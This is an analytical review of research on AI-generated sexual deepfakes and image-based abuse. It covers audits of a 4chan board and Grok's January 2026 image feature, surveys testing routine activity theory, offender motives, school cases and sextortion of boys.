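Cui and colleagues used software to sort this material. One program picked out the sexual images, and a second picked out those that AI had generated. A third looked for real photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing, which the second tended to miss. For the videos, they checked a random 200, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all 8,203. With 15,902 images, that made 24,105 items.

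A language model then classified whether each item showed a celebrity, which Cui and colleagues defined broadly enough to include anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. A second pass over the whole picture checked the first classification. By this method, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities (53.5% of the images and 60.3% of the videos). About 2,700 celebrities appeared, and the fifty most popular accounted for 38% of the celebrity items.

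Cui and colleagues did not count the number of different private people, but they report that each appeared in only a few items. The 55.8% figure is a share of items, so the share of individuals who were private depends on how many items each person appeared in. Celebrities appeared in about four items each. If private people appeared in two each, they would make up about 71% of the individuals on the board, and if they appeared in one each, about 83%.

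The requests were skewed even more toward private people. Another program identified 16,876 requests, of which 12,615 were for private people and 4,261 for celebrities, a ratio of almost three to one. Users who asked for a celebrity got a result slightly more often, in 25% of cases against 22%, so the makers did not favour private people overall. These rates are probably too low, because Cui and colleagues had to match faces between a request and the images posted later in the same thread, and the software fails on unclear faces.

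A few makers strongly influenced the board. Sixty-one users who posted under a name produced about a fifth of all the items, and one of them made 780. Some set rules for the threads they opened, and one accepted only people from real life, not celebrities or Instagram personalities. Others asked requesters to name the woman and state their relationship to her, and promised to favour those who did. Requests rose when the busiest maker opened a new thread. Private people may therefore have been the majority of targets partly because of the preferences of a few makers during those six weeks.

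### How much of the shift is real

Cui and colleagues describe a shift from celebrities to private people, contrasting their figure of 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier studies. They give the lower figure only in their summary, without a source. It probably comes from Han and colleagues, who reported that 95.3% of the people most often depicted on MrDeepFakes were women. If so, 4.7% is the share who were not women and doesn't measure fame.

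MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets, and required them to have at least 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on one of several other platforms. The moderators hardly enforced this. Han and colleagues looked up 1,942 of the people depicted on the site and found that 271 of them, or 14%, fell far below the limits. These included 38 Guatemalan newsreaders with little or no following, all targeted by two users. Han and colleagues thought 14% was probably too low, because they had looked up only the more frequently depicted half of the people on the site. But the figure may also include some people who closed their accounts after the abuse.

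A rise from 14% to 55.8% would still be large, but the two figures come from places with opposite rules. A site that forbids private targets will show few of them whatever offenders want, and people who wanted them presumably went elsewhere. Some still asked on MrDeepFakes, where eight buyers in a random sample of 263 paid requests said openly that the target was not a celebrity. One wanted a fake of a girl he liked. Another wanted one of his partner, and he seems to have got his video within a week of sending a few photographs. Even before the latest tools appeared, some offenders clearly wanted fakes of people they knew. Nobody counted such fakes on a site without rules in 2023, so nobody can say how much their share has grown.

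The classifier's errors are a smaller problem. Cui and colleagues tested it on 100 images that people had labelled, and it got 88 right. It is likely to mistake celebrities for private people, because it was instructed to name a celebrity only when very confident, and face recognition can't reveal that a stranger has 40,000 followers. If all its mistakes were of this kind, the true share of private people would be about 44%. With a sample of only 100, the accuracy could really be as low as 80%, but even in that worst case private people would make up about 36% of the items.

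Better evidence that the effort required affects who is targeted comes from the 4chan audit, where the rules were the same for all targets. The most common image model on the board, for which users share many versions adapted to one person's face, produced 36% of the fully generated celebrity images and 18% of those of private people. Users had shared 864 explicit models of particular people, nearly all of them female celebrities. Video tools can animate a single photograph without any adaptation, and private people had their largest share among the videos. This is what one would expect if the need for many pictures to adapt a model had been protecting them. The gap between videos and images is only seven points, though, and the toolmakers' own rules could account for some of it.

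It would also solve the puzzle in the invented example, where a uniform drop in effort left the mix of images unchanged. The drop was not uniform, because offenders already had thousands of pictures of every actress, so a tool that needs only one saved them little collecting. For private people, the tool removed the need for many pictures, which had often been impossible to get. For images of private people to rise from 17% to 56% of the total in that example, each potential offender would have to be about six times as likely to act against a private person as against a celebrity. That is plausible if the private person is someone he sees every day.

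Cui and colleagues conclude that offenders are turning to people in their own social circles, but their audit measured whether the target was famous, not whether the requester knew her. A stranger whose holiday picture was copied from an open profile would also count as a private person. Threads in which makers demanded to know the relationship show that some requesters did know their targets, but not how many.

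### Grok in January 2026

At the end of December 2025, image-based abuse became much easier almost overnight for a very large number of people. Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, edit any image posted there with one click. Users did not have to find a special website, save a photograph or pay, and the person in the picture had often posted it themselves. Use of the feature surged on 29 December. X restricted it to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January.

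The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok's image feature produced about three million sexualised, photorealistic images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. The centre, a campaigning organisation that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images the feature produced in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised and photorealistic. Researchers checked by hand the images that seemed to show children and counted 101, which scales up to about 23,000 in the full set.

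The random sample is large enough that chance would shift the main estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer cases, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The centre's method of counting matters more than sampling error. Its definition of a sexualised image includes a person in underwear or swimwear, which is much broader than the explicit material in the 4chan audit. It did not collect the users' instructions or the original pictures, so some of the three million may show invented people, users who edited their own photographs, or pictures that were already sexual before Grok edited them. Three million is an upper limit on the number of abusive images in the sample's categories, and the true number could be well below it.

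The 4chan board produced about 590 items a day, while Grok produced about 273,000 sexualised images a day. If only one in a hundred of Grok's images was a fake of a real person made without consent, that would still be more than four times the board's output. Grok's users were ordinary account holders on a mainstream platform, and most of them had presumably never visited a nudify website. Many of them must previously have been held back by small obstacles, such as having to look for a tool.

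The tool also received enormous publicity, and Grok posted its images in public replies, where other users could see them and copy the idea. Some people may not have wanted to make such images until they had the tool to do it. In terms of the model, the benefit rose while the cost fell, and users' decisions were far from independent.

The centre named some of the public figures in the images, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, and described a picture of a healthcare worker in uniform. It did not estimate what share of the people pictured were private individuals, so the episode shows how quickly the volume of images responds to cost but not whether the choice of targets changed. The restriction to paying users on 9 January would have been a natural test, since it raised the price while leaving the tool and the publicity in place, but the sample ends on 8 January.

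## Whether a person's own online activity predicts abuse

Because a fake now needs only one photograph, it is less clear that a person's online habits affect their risk of abuse. Routine activity theory predicts more abuse of people who spend more time online, post more, send intimate pictures or talk to strangers, but researchers have tested this mostly on abuse with real images.

### What surveys of habits found

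*A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, by Powell, Scott and colleagues, reports the most detailed test. In 2019 they surveyed 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 from an online panel in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 37.7% reported experiencing image-based abuse at least once since the age of 16. Respondents also answered nine questions about online dating, such as whether they had used a dating app, and ten about sexual images, such as whether they had sent a nude picture to someone they had just met. Anyone who had done at least one of these things, even rarely, counted as having the habit.

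| Habit or act, at least once | Victims among people without it | Victims among people with it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating | 12% | 47% | 3.10 (1.77–5.45) |
| Making, sending or requesting sexual images | 14% | 56% | 5.03 (3.46–7.30) |
| Taking a sexual image of somebody without consent | 29% | 82% | 2.96 (2.25–3.88) |
| Sharing one without consent | 32% | 90% | 2.02 (1.39–2.94) |
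| Threatening to share one | 32% | 94% | 2.78 (1.85–4.17) |

The last column comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, including age, sexuality, disability and attitudes to the abuse. Odds are the number of victims for every non-victim. An odds ratio of 5 multiplies the odds by five, which would raise a risk of 10% to about 36%.

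These effects are large, but the measures are crude. About three quarters of the sample had dated online by this definition, which counts someone who opened a dating app once the same as someone who used one every night. The study therefore can't show whether risk rises with the amount of exposure.

The odds ratios also seem to cover a narrower group of victims than the percentages do. Powell and colleagues report that their regression correctly classified 98.1% of non-victims, 56.1% of victims and 92.1% of everyone. Those figures are compatible only if about 14% of the sample counted as victims, and 14.1% reported all three kinds of abuse, meaning that somebody had taken, shared and threatened to share an image of them. Anyone who ticked yes to every question would be in that group and would also have reported dating, sending pictures and offending. Suspiciously, 94% of those who admitted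 threatening somebody also reported being victims, although some of this overlap is probably real. False answers have probably inflated every odds ratio in the table, by an unknown amount.

*Image-Based Sexual Abuse Against Adolescents in Tanzania* (Jia, 2026) used a better sample, a stratified random one of 1,014 people aged 12 to 20. It used Tobit models, which suit a score that is zero for many respondents. The risk of abuse rose with weekend internet use, attractiveness as a target and proximity to offenders. Adolescents from smaller households were at higher risk on weekdays but lower risk at weekends. The theory could explain either result by who is at home to notice what a teenager is doing, but it didn't obviously predict the reversal, so the finding needs repeating elsewhere.

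In an earlier paper, *Assessing online sexual exploitation among secondary school students in Tanzania*, Li, Jia and Mlyakado (2024) found that online sexual exploitation rose with exposure and suitability, and that proximity to offenders mattered more in rural areas. But both papers sampled 1,014 students aged 12 to 20, almost certainly the same people, so the earlier one does not repeat the finding in a new sample.

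For her doctoral dissertation, *Tangled Webs* (2020), Henriksen surveyed undergraduates at two large American universities about the sharing of their sexual images without consent. She measured exposure by texting and hours online, and proximity by the number of online friends, conversations with strangers and friends' misconduct. Her measures of suitability as a target included posting personal information, sexting and having been photographed or filmed nude. She found moderate support for the theory.

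The last two of those measures are almost preconditions for the offence, since a leak requires a picture. Henriksen cites an estimate that 80% of revenge-porn victims had taken the pictures themselves. The need for a picture must also explain part of the largest odds ratio in the table above, so that ratio is only weak evidence about whether being very active online is dangerous.

Contact with strangers seems less important than safety advice often implies. When Powell and colleagues asked victims about their most significant experience, only 10.8% attributed it to a stranger or an unknown person. In eSafety's *Online sexual victimisation of children and young people in Australia* (2024), 3,500 Australians aged 16 to 24 described experiences from before they turned 18. Other adolescents were the most common sharers of their sexual images, while unknown adults were the most common source of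 sexual solicitation. Talking to strangers could therefore predict solicitation well but image-based abuse poorly.

Few other studies have tested whether a person's online activity predicts abuse. In a review of 60 studies of image-based abuse, Parton and Rogers (2025) found only 11 that reported predictors of becoming a victim. The predictors included using dating apps, taking part in coercive sexting, suffering sexual violence from a partner and committing image-based abuse oneself.

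Reviews disagree about how well routine activity theory explains online crime in general. *Cyber-Routine Activities Theory and Cybercrime Victimization*, a meta-analysis presented at a conference in 2017, began with 88 studies and found that people's online lifestyle and digital protection both had significant effects. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) calls the findings inconsistent. Leukfeldt and Yar tested the theory on six online crimes in a sample of 9,161 people and found that visibility clearly mattered, while some other elements applied less well.

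Much of this research concerns offences such as phishing and hacking, in which offenders target anyone they can reach. Being easy to find should matter a great deal for these offences, but less when a man wants a picture of a particular woman and already has her phone number.

### Cause and coincidence

The surveys in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Tanzania questioned each person only once. Powell and colleagues asked whether respondents had ever dated online and whether anyone had abused them since they turned 16, so the abuse may have happened years before a respondent first dated online.

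Age could explain some of the link between online activity and abuse. Victims in that survey averaged 35 and other respondents 41, and younger people are also more likely to date online and send pictures. The regression adjusts for age, but it assumes that each extra year lowers the odds of abuse by the same proportion, about 2%. If risk is concentrated in the late teens and early twenties, some of the effect of age will still appear as an effect of online dating.

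Temperament may also affect who is abused. Mikkola (2020) compared online crime in the United States, Finland, Spain and South Korea. In every country except South Korea, people with low self-control were more likely to be victims, partly because of their online routines and partly for other reasons. Powell and colleagues didn't measure self-control, so it may explain some of the effect they attribute to habits.

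Abuse can also change how people behave online. In *A routine activity perspective*, Reyns (2015) used a large Canadian survey from 2009 and found that people who protected themselves more online were more often victims of phishing, hacking and malware. This is the opposite of what routine activity theory predicts, probably because people tighten their security after something goes wrong. An Adelaide University study of grooming found that children who used privacy settings and similar measures were just as likely to receive suspicious messages as those who did not. Russell Brewer, one of the researchers, suggested that some had adopted the measures after receiving such messages. The same process would make posting look safer than it is, because a woman who closes her accounts after somebody circulates a fake of her would appear in a later survey as a victim who hardly posts.

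A link between sharing intimate pictures and abuse can be misleading, because abuse can cause the sharing. An extortionist who has one picture often demands more. Parton and Rogers describe a study in which sexual violence by a partner predicted sextortion, whereas physical and psychological violence did not. If a partner forces a woman to pose for pictures and later threatens to publish them, a survey will count her as someone who both shared pictures and was abused, although the partner caused both.

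A better study would measure people's online habits first and then count the abuse they suffer over the following years. Until one exists, the evidence is stronger for some predicted effects than for others. Sharing intimate pictures must raise the risk of a leak. Online dating probably raises it too, since it adds people who may later have a picture or bear a grudge. The evidence that spending more hours online raises the risk of abuse is weak.

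### Why abuse happens to the same people

Victims of image-based abuse often suffer more than one incident. In the survey by Powell and colleagues, 59% of the victims who described their most significant experience said the same person had also abused them in another way, and 21% said that person had committed further image-based abuse. In *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022) found that victims of altered sexual images also tended to suffer other abuse.

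Pedersen, Bakken and colleagues surveyed 9,825 adolescents in Oslo for *Sexual Victimization in the Digital Age* (2022). Over the previous year, 2.9% had suffered image-based abuse, 4.3% physical sexual abuse and 1.7% both. If the two kinds of abuse were independent, at most about 0.3% would have suffered both.

Criminologists explain such clustering in two ways. Some people may have a higher risk all along, because of where they live, whom they know or who they are, and the first incident reveals it. Or the first incident may itself raise the risk of the next. Both explanations can produce the same figures. Suppose a tenth of a population has a 30% risk of abuse every year, everyone else has a 2% risk, and no incident affects any other. In the first year, 4.8% of people become victims, and 62.5% of these victims belong to the high-risk tenth. In the second year, 19.5% of these victims are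 abused again, while about 4% of the people who were not abused in the first year become victims. A survey would find previous victims nearly five times as likely to be abused, and it could find the same if everyone had started with equal risk and the first incident had raised it.

Both readings are plausible for image-based abuse. The first incident can lead to further abuse because a picture stays in circulation, where other people can copy it, and an extortionist who has received one payment has reason to ask for another. With AI, offenders can also share an image model adapted to a woman's face. Lasting differences between people's circumstances are equally plausible, for example when a girl sits every day among the same hostile classmates.

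The 59% figure fits a third possibility, that one man keeps abusing the same woman. Her risk is then high because of him, and it may fall to the average once he loses interest or somebody stops him. Criminologists can easily mistake this for a lasting trait of the victim. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and record whether the same offender was responsible each time.

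### When a face is enough

Fakes also threaten people who have never shared an intimate picture, so having shared one predicts less well who will become a victim. In a hypothetical example, 10% of people who have shared an intimate picture suffer a leak, nobody else can, and everyone faces the same additional risk of a fake. As that additional risk grows, the relative difference in risk between the two groups shrinks.

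| Risk of a fake | Sharers who become victims | Non-sharers who become victims | Sharers' risk compared with non-sharers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 0% | Only sharers are at risk |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 10.9 times |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 19.0% | 10.0% | 1.9 times |

Sharing pictures becomes a much weaker predictor of who is victimised. If half the population are sharers, people who have never shared anything make up none of the victims in the first row and about a third in the last. Not sending a picture still avoids nearly as much risk as before, because the gap in risk between sharers and non-sharers only shrinks from ten percentage points to nine.

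Posting ordinary photographs should lose predictive power for a different reason. An offender may need only one usable picture, and a few photographs are almost as likely to include one as hundreds are. If each photograph has an even chance of being clear enough to use, an account with one picture has a 50% chance of containing a usable one, and an account with five has a 97% chance. Going from five to five hundred adds almost nothing. Most adults who use social media probably have more than five pictures online, often including some posted by friends.

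A busy account still makes its owner known to more people. In the earlier model, where each potential offender has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting, the risk is 18% for someone known to 200 people and 33% for someone known to 400. Followers who are strangers should count for less than friends. On this argument, the number of people who know a person should predict fakes better than the number of pictures the person posts. Dating should also remain a predictor, since its effect never depended only on images.

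The Grok episode is a reason to think that posting more can raise a person's risk. X users could use the tool on any photograph that appeared in their feeds, so they didn't need to have a victim in mind. Each new post gives an impulsive offender another opportunity, and someone who posts daily should run more risk than someone who posted five pictures years ago. Whether the volume of posting matters may therefore depend on whether most fakes come from people who set out to find a victim or from people who happen upon one.

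No study appears to have tested any of this by comparing how well the same habits predict leaks and fakes. The existing surveys are also too old, because cheap tools that can make a fake from one photograph were rare or unknown for most of the time they cover. Powell and colleagues collected their answers in 2019, and Henriksen finished her dissertation in 2020. Jia's paper appeared in 2026, but if its respondents are those of the earlier Tanzanian paper, they answered before 2024.

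The closest thing to a test is a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 by Adelaide University researchers in early 2026. ICMEC Australia, the child-protection organisation that supported the work, reports in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026) that AI featured in more than one in four cases of image-based abuse, and that the experiences reached beyond the groups traditionally considered most at risk. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) adds that girls suffered more online sexual abuse overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be targeted when AI was involved.

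If online exposure no longer distinguished victims from other people, victims would probably be more varied. The wider spread of victims is only weak evidence of this, because sex and group membership do not measure how much someone posts. The doubts about men's higher figures in the adult surveys also apply to boys. A proper test would be to ask the same people how many pictures they post, how many people follow them and whether they have shared intimate images, and then record leaks and fakes separately.

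### Blame, power and the choice of target

Many feminist scholars object to this line of research because it looks for the causes of abuse in what victims do. They worry that a list of risky habits becomes advice to avoid them, so that women leave dating apps, close their accounts and give up part of their working or social lives while offenders give up nothing. Anyone who ignores the advice and is then abused seems partly to blame.

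Attitudes of that kind are common. Powell and colleagues asked respondents to rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with six statements, such as that a woman who sends her partner a nude picture shouldn't be surprised to find it online. The average answer was 3.8, just below the midpoint. Respondents mostly rejected statements that excused or minimized the abuse, with an average of 2.5.

Defenders of the theory can reply that identifying a cause doesn't assign guilt. A burglar is to blame whether or not a window was open. Hung warns against using the theory to blame victims, and points instead to platforms, the law, schools and families. The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't stop people from using the theory to blame victims. AI has strengthened the critics' practical case, because the only advice that would prevent fakes is to keep one's face off the internet entirely.

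Critics also complain that a theory which takes motivated offenders for granted can't explain why so many of them are men and why their friends so often let them carry on. Martin Schwartz and Victoria Pitts tried to fix this in a 1995 study of sexual assault among American university students. They kept the structure of routine activity theory but used feminist research to explain the offenders' motivation, arguing that some groups of men on campus encouraged each other to see assault as acceptable. They found that women who often went out drinking were more likely to have been assaulted, as routine activity theory alone would predict, and so were women whose male friends got women drunk to have sex with them.

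This second finding improves prediction because it is about the men. A woman may drink the same amount in two social circles but face a different risk in each. For fakes, the feminist version predicts that a school or workplace where men trade and applaud such pictures will have more victims than one where women post just as much but men do this less. Researchers could test this by asking people in each place what their friends approve of. Knowing what the men approve of is less helpful for predicting which woman they will choose.

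In the survey by Powell and colleagues, men and women were about equally likely to report abuse. But among those who described their most significant experience of abuse, 22% of women and 15% of men said the abuser had also tried to control them. Unequal power seems to predict what else happens to a victim better than it predicts who reports abuse.

Target congruence explains more exactly whom offenders choose. David Finkelhor and Nancy Asdigian proposed it in 1996 because lifestyle theories, designed for street crime by strangers, explained little about attacks on children by parents or acquaintances. They argued that a person's characteristics can attract an offender in three ways, whatever the person does. The person may be less able to resist or deter an attack. They may have a characteristic the offender wants, such as being female when the offender is a man sexually interested in women.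 Or they may have one that provokes the offender's hostility, such as being gay when the offender is a homophobic bully. In a national survey of Americans aged 10 to 16, adding measures of these characteristics to lifestyle measures improved predictions of sexual assault, assault by parents and assault by people outside the family.

The 2019 survey had a similar result for image-based abuse. After adjustment for dating, sharing pictures and the other factors in the regression, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents still had 1.6 times the odds of heterosexual respondents, and people who needed help with movement or communication had 2.6 times the odds of those who did not, so habits do not fully explain either difference. The disability result is larger but less certain, because 22% of the sample said they needed such help, compared with census figures for disability of 14% to 18%. People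 who tick yes to everything would also be counted in that group.

Target congruence also avoids much of the trouble over blame, because nobody can sensibly advise a teenager to change their sexual orientation or disability. It should remain nearly as useful when tools are cheap. Offenders who make fakes don't need an intimate picture, but they still have reasons for preferring one person to another. As differences in exposure matter less, characteristics such as sexual orientation and disability should account for more of the remaining differences in who is targeted.

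Researchers can use congruence to explain the choice of any victim after an incident, because almost any characteristic will fit some offender's wishes. To predict who will be targeted, they have to start from the offender's aim, since offenders with different aims would choose different people from the same set of photographs.

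## Whom offenders choose, by motive and relationship

Most evidence about offenders' aims comes from offenders themselves, who have reasons to hide or play down those aims. The RMIT team asked the 3.2% of its respondents who admitted offending (about 230 people) why they did it and whom they targeted, and Hedrih summarises their answers.

### What offenders say they wanted

People who had shared AI-generated intimate imagery mostly called it a joke, while those who had made it most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Hostility was less common, but 22% of those who had made images and 26% of those who had shared them wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Money motivated 12% of the makers and 20% of the sharers. These figures rest on small numbers of people, since 12% of the makers is at most about 28.

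Current and former sexual partners were the most common targets. Men, younger people, people with disabilities and non-white respondents were more likely to admit offending, although in Britain the difference for non-white respondents disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Less educated people also seemed more likely to offend, but the same adjustment removed that difference in the whole sample.

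More of the sharers had shared images of men than of women. This is surprising if most offenders are men and partners are their most common targets, since most of the images should then show women. Partners may be the largest group of targets but make up less than half of the total, with jokes about male friends accounting for the rest. A breakdown of the relationships by the target's sex would help to settle this.

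Sexual gratification was a leading reason for viewing fakes but not among the most common reasons people gave for making them. It may be underreported, since people probably find it easier to tell a researcher that they made a fake as a joke than that they made sexual images of a colleague for their own use.

### How a motive leads to a target

In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) asked offenders how they had picked their targets. In June 2024 they interviewed ten offenders and fifteen victims in Australia, found through a recruitment company. The researchers identified four motives: causing harm, winning friends' approval, curiosity and money.

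Offenders who wanted to cause harm always chose a partner, a former partner or somebody who had turned them down. One man took photographs from the Facebook page of a boyfriend who had cheated on him and left, turned them into sexual fakes, and used them in profiles impersonating the ex-boyfriend on three dating apps. Another man had been in a relationship with a woman who worked for him. When she ended it, he sent fakes of her to workplace WhatsApp groups and to one that included her adult daughter. Each man wanted to harm a particular person, so it made no difference how visible the victims were to strangers.

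Offenders who wanted their friends' approval chose targets those friends would find funny. One offender made images of male friends in sexual acts with other men for their stag parties. Another chose a friend whom the group already teased for seeming gay. Döring and Le argue that a fake sexual image does women a kind of harm that has no equivalent for men, because people already judge women's sexuality more harshly. These two cases suggest a partial equivalent, since the images are funny only if the friends think it humiliating for a man to seem gay. That stigma would also explain which men become targets.

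The same wish for approval can also lead offenders to choose female victims. One man in the study belonged to an online group in which up to twenty people edited sexual pictures of a member's former girlfriend. They decided she was "fair game" because she had posted pictures of herself on OnlyFans, a subscription site. Most of them had presumably never met her and learned of her through her past relationship with that member.

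Offenders motivated by curiosity have the least reason to prefer one target over another. They need only a clear photograph of a face to see what a tool can do, and the photographs on their phones mostly show people they know. Flynn and colleagues found this motive especially among offenders over 35, who had grown up without such technology, though it was seldom their only motive. If cheaper tools draw in people with weaker motives, curious offenders should be among the fastest-growing groups.

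All ten offenders had shared what they made, and sexual desire is not one of the four motives. Both facts probably reflect who agrees to a recorded interview. Offenders and the people around them write more freely on Reddit, where they can stay anonymous. Le and Döring (2026) collected 134 opening posts about specific cases, published between 2017 and early 2025, for *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*. Offenders wrote 30, victims 43 and bystanders 61.

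In five of the seven discussions that Le and Döring read closely, the offender made the images mainly for sexual gratification. One man wrote that he no longer watched ordinary pornography because he preferred fakes of his female friends. Another had made and deleted fakes of a girl he liked, and felt so guilty that he had thought of suicide. A third discussion began when a man found a folder on his brother's computer containing fakes of many women they both knew.

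Across all 134 posts, the offender was a friend or acquaintance of the victim in 50%, a stranger in 27.6%, a current or former partner in 18.7%, a relative in 18.7% and a colleague in 6.7%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could describe several victims. Women were victims in 115 of the posts and men in two.

### What these samples cannot show

Neither study can show how common each motive or relationship is. Flynn and colleagues found fewer cases involving partners than earlier research on real images had, but they attribute this to how they recruited participants and don't conclude that partners rarely make fakes.

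The Reddit posts are also biased, because people post when they discover something about someone they know. In 54 of the posts, the bystander was the offender's current or former partner, often a woman who had found the images on her boyfriend's computer or phone. A woman who finds fakes of a film star has less reason to ask strangers whether to warn the star. A man whose friends have made a joke image of him may see nothing to ask about, which could explain why men are almost absent as targets in the posts, although they are a majority of the targets that sharers reported in the survey. Le and Döring also didn't screen out invented stories.

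They nevertheless call proximity, meaning that the offender knows the victim personally, a central risk factor. Because there are far more strangers than acquaintances, testing this requires comparing how likely each acquaintance and each stranger is to offend, not just counting offenders. Suppose that 200 people know a woman and 20,000 strangers could easily find her photograph. If acquaintances make up 70% of those who target her, roughly as in the Reddit posts, each acquaintance is about 230 times as likely to do so as each stranger. If the posts greatly overstate this share and it is really only 10%, each acquaintance is still 11 times as likely, so the claim about proximity holds even if the sample is severely biased.

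Personal relationships are more useful for predicting likely offenders than likely victims, because nearly everybody has friends, colleagues and former partners. People differ in how many of their acquaintances would commit image-based abuse, and they usually can't know the number. But people who might commit it are concentrated in some places, and schools are the clearest example.

### Schools

A girl at school spends her days among hundreds of people about her age, many of whom follow her on social media and have photographs of her. Some are boys who are attracted to her, have quarrelled with her or want to impress their friends. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that in October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used photographs from social media to make explicit fakes of more than 30 girls at the school.

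An offender who can make another image for a few cents doesn't have to choose between classmates. At Westfield, being a girl at the school probably mattered more than anything that distinguished the 30 victims from the other girls there. Target congruence would explain why the boys picked girls, and proximity would explain why they picked girls from their own school. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), schools report that students who use nudify apps on their peers mostly target girls.

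Press reports show that such cases happen but not how often, and three recent American surveys of young people disagree widely on how common they are. The surveys are one of teenagers by Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families about media; *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the child-safety charity Thorn; and *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, by Steel (2026).

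| Survey | When | Sample | Respondents who had made images | Respondents who said they were victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | September–October 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | 2% (fake nudes of somebody else) | 6% |
| Steel | January 2025 | 557 people aged 13–17 | 55.3% (nudified images, mostly of themselves) | 36.3% |
| Common Sense Media | Autumn 2025 | 1,314 people aged 13–17 | 8% (AI-generated sexual content of any kind) | Not among the key findings |

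The surveys asked different questions, which explains part of the gap. Steel's 55% describes teenagers who used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves, so it doesn't measure how many abused others. But 36.3% also said somebody had made such an image of them without permission, six times Thorn's figure.

There are several reasons to doubt Steel's rates. He cites a meta-analysis in which 14.8% of young people had made and sent sexual images of any kind. If his figure is right, nearly four times as many have made an AI-generated nude of themselves. His respondents' answers also did not vary with age, although one would expect 17-year-olds to have done this more than 13-year-olds. Of the 936 young people who agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, so the survey company often seems to have been wrong about who was answering. The company did remove people who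 answered too fast or in obvious patterns.

The sample was also highly selective. The company showed the consent form to 9,098 parents, who could read the questions first, and only 967 agreed. If Common Sense Media's 8% is right for all teenagers and Steel's 55.3% is right for those whose parents agreed, the rate among everyone else would be about 2.4%. The children of the parents who agreed would then be more than twenty times as likely to have made such images, and selection alone is unlikely to have had so large an effect. Steel also found that boys made images of their peers more often than girls did, with and without permission. This finding is more credible than his totals because Common Sense Media found a similar difference in its survey, where 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI-generated sexual content.

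Common Sense Media's figures also show that the AI-generated sexual content teenagers see differs from what they and people they know make. Among teenagers who had seen such content, 64% had seen it of celebrities and 24% of themselves or people they knew. Among those who had made it or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. Some of these images will have been consensual pictures of the makers themselves, so 63% is not a rate of abuse. The contrast still suggests that images of classmates circulate less widely than images of celebrities, as one would expect from the many requests for images of private people on 4chan.

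### Images that nobody else sees

Only 24 people in Thorn's survey had made a fake nude of somebody else. Of these, 74% had made images of girls or women, though with so few people the true share could be from about 55% to 90%. More of them had depicted an adult (62%) than a minor (36%), which is not very surprising because the sample included people up to age 20. Their reasons included sexual curiosity, pleasure, pressure from friends and revenge. A 14-year-old boy said he wanted to get back at people who had bullied him.

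About 30% had shared the images with people at their school, and 27% had never shown them to anyone. That 27% is only six or seven people, so the estimate is very rough, but some of the Reddit posts also describe offenders who kept the images to themselves. These offenders aren't trying to amuse an audience or destroy someone's reputation, so they are likely to choose people they are attracted to, and for most male offenders these will be women.

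Ignorance of the harm doesn't seem to explain why boys make more of these images. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people said that fake nudes harm the person shown. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025), a news article on the survey, reports only a slight difference between the sexes, with 10% of boys and 7% of girls aged 15 to 17 saying that the harm depends on the situation. People can believe that such images do harm and still excuse their own, as Flynn and colleagues' interviewees often did when they agreed that fakes could hurt other people but insisted that theirs were obviously a joke.

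### Extortion for money

Most victims of sextortion for money, by contrast, are male. Report Remove, a British service, lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves and have them taken down. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, sextortion reports to the service in 2026 have already passed the total for 2025, and 95% of them involve boys.

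An extortionist of this kind uses the picture only as a threat, so he looks for a person who will answer a stranger, panic, pay and tell nobody. He usually poses as an attractive young woman, which works mainly on boys and men who are interested in women. Australia's eSafety Commissioner designed a recent campaign against sextortion around this approach, with AI-generated videos of attractive women luring men into scams, according to the magazine Policing Insight.

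Strangers who want sexual images seem to approach girls somewhat more than boys, while those who want money approach boys almost exclusively. In Thorn's survey, 41% of girls and women said that someone they had met online had asked them for sexual images before they turned 18, compared with 36% of all respondents.

A modest difference in how boys and girls respond could produce a figure as extreme as 95%. Suppose an extortionist posing as a young woman messages 500 boys and 500 girls, and 5% of the boys and 1% of the girls are drawn in. His victims are 25 boys and 5 girls, so 83% are boys. If he then sends all 1,000 messages to boys, he gets 50 victims instead of 30. If half of all extortionists made this change and the rest kept messaging both sexes equally, about 94% of victims would be boys. These numbers are invented, but an extortionist who learned from results like these would soon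 stop approaching girls.

The 95% figure covers only people who reported to one service, and girls who are threatened by a former boyfriend may turn to someone else or not think of it as sextortion. Among adults, the offender is often someone the victim knows. In the ten-country survey, 4.8% of respondents admitted threatening to share somebody's intimate images, and Zheng reports that the most common type of offender was a current or former partner. Offenders can use such threats to control a person as well as to get money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sexual deepfakes in abuse between partners disproportionately affect women.

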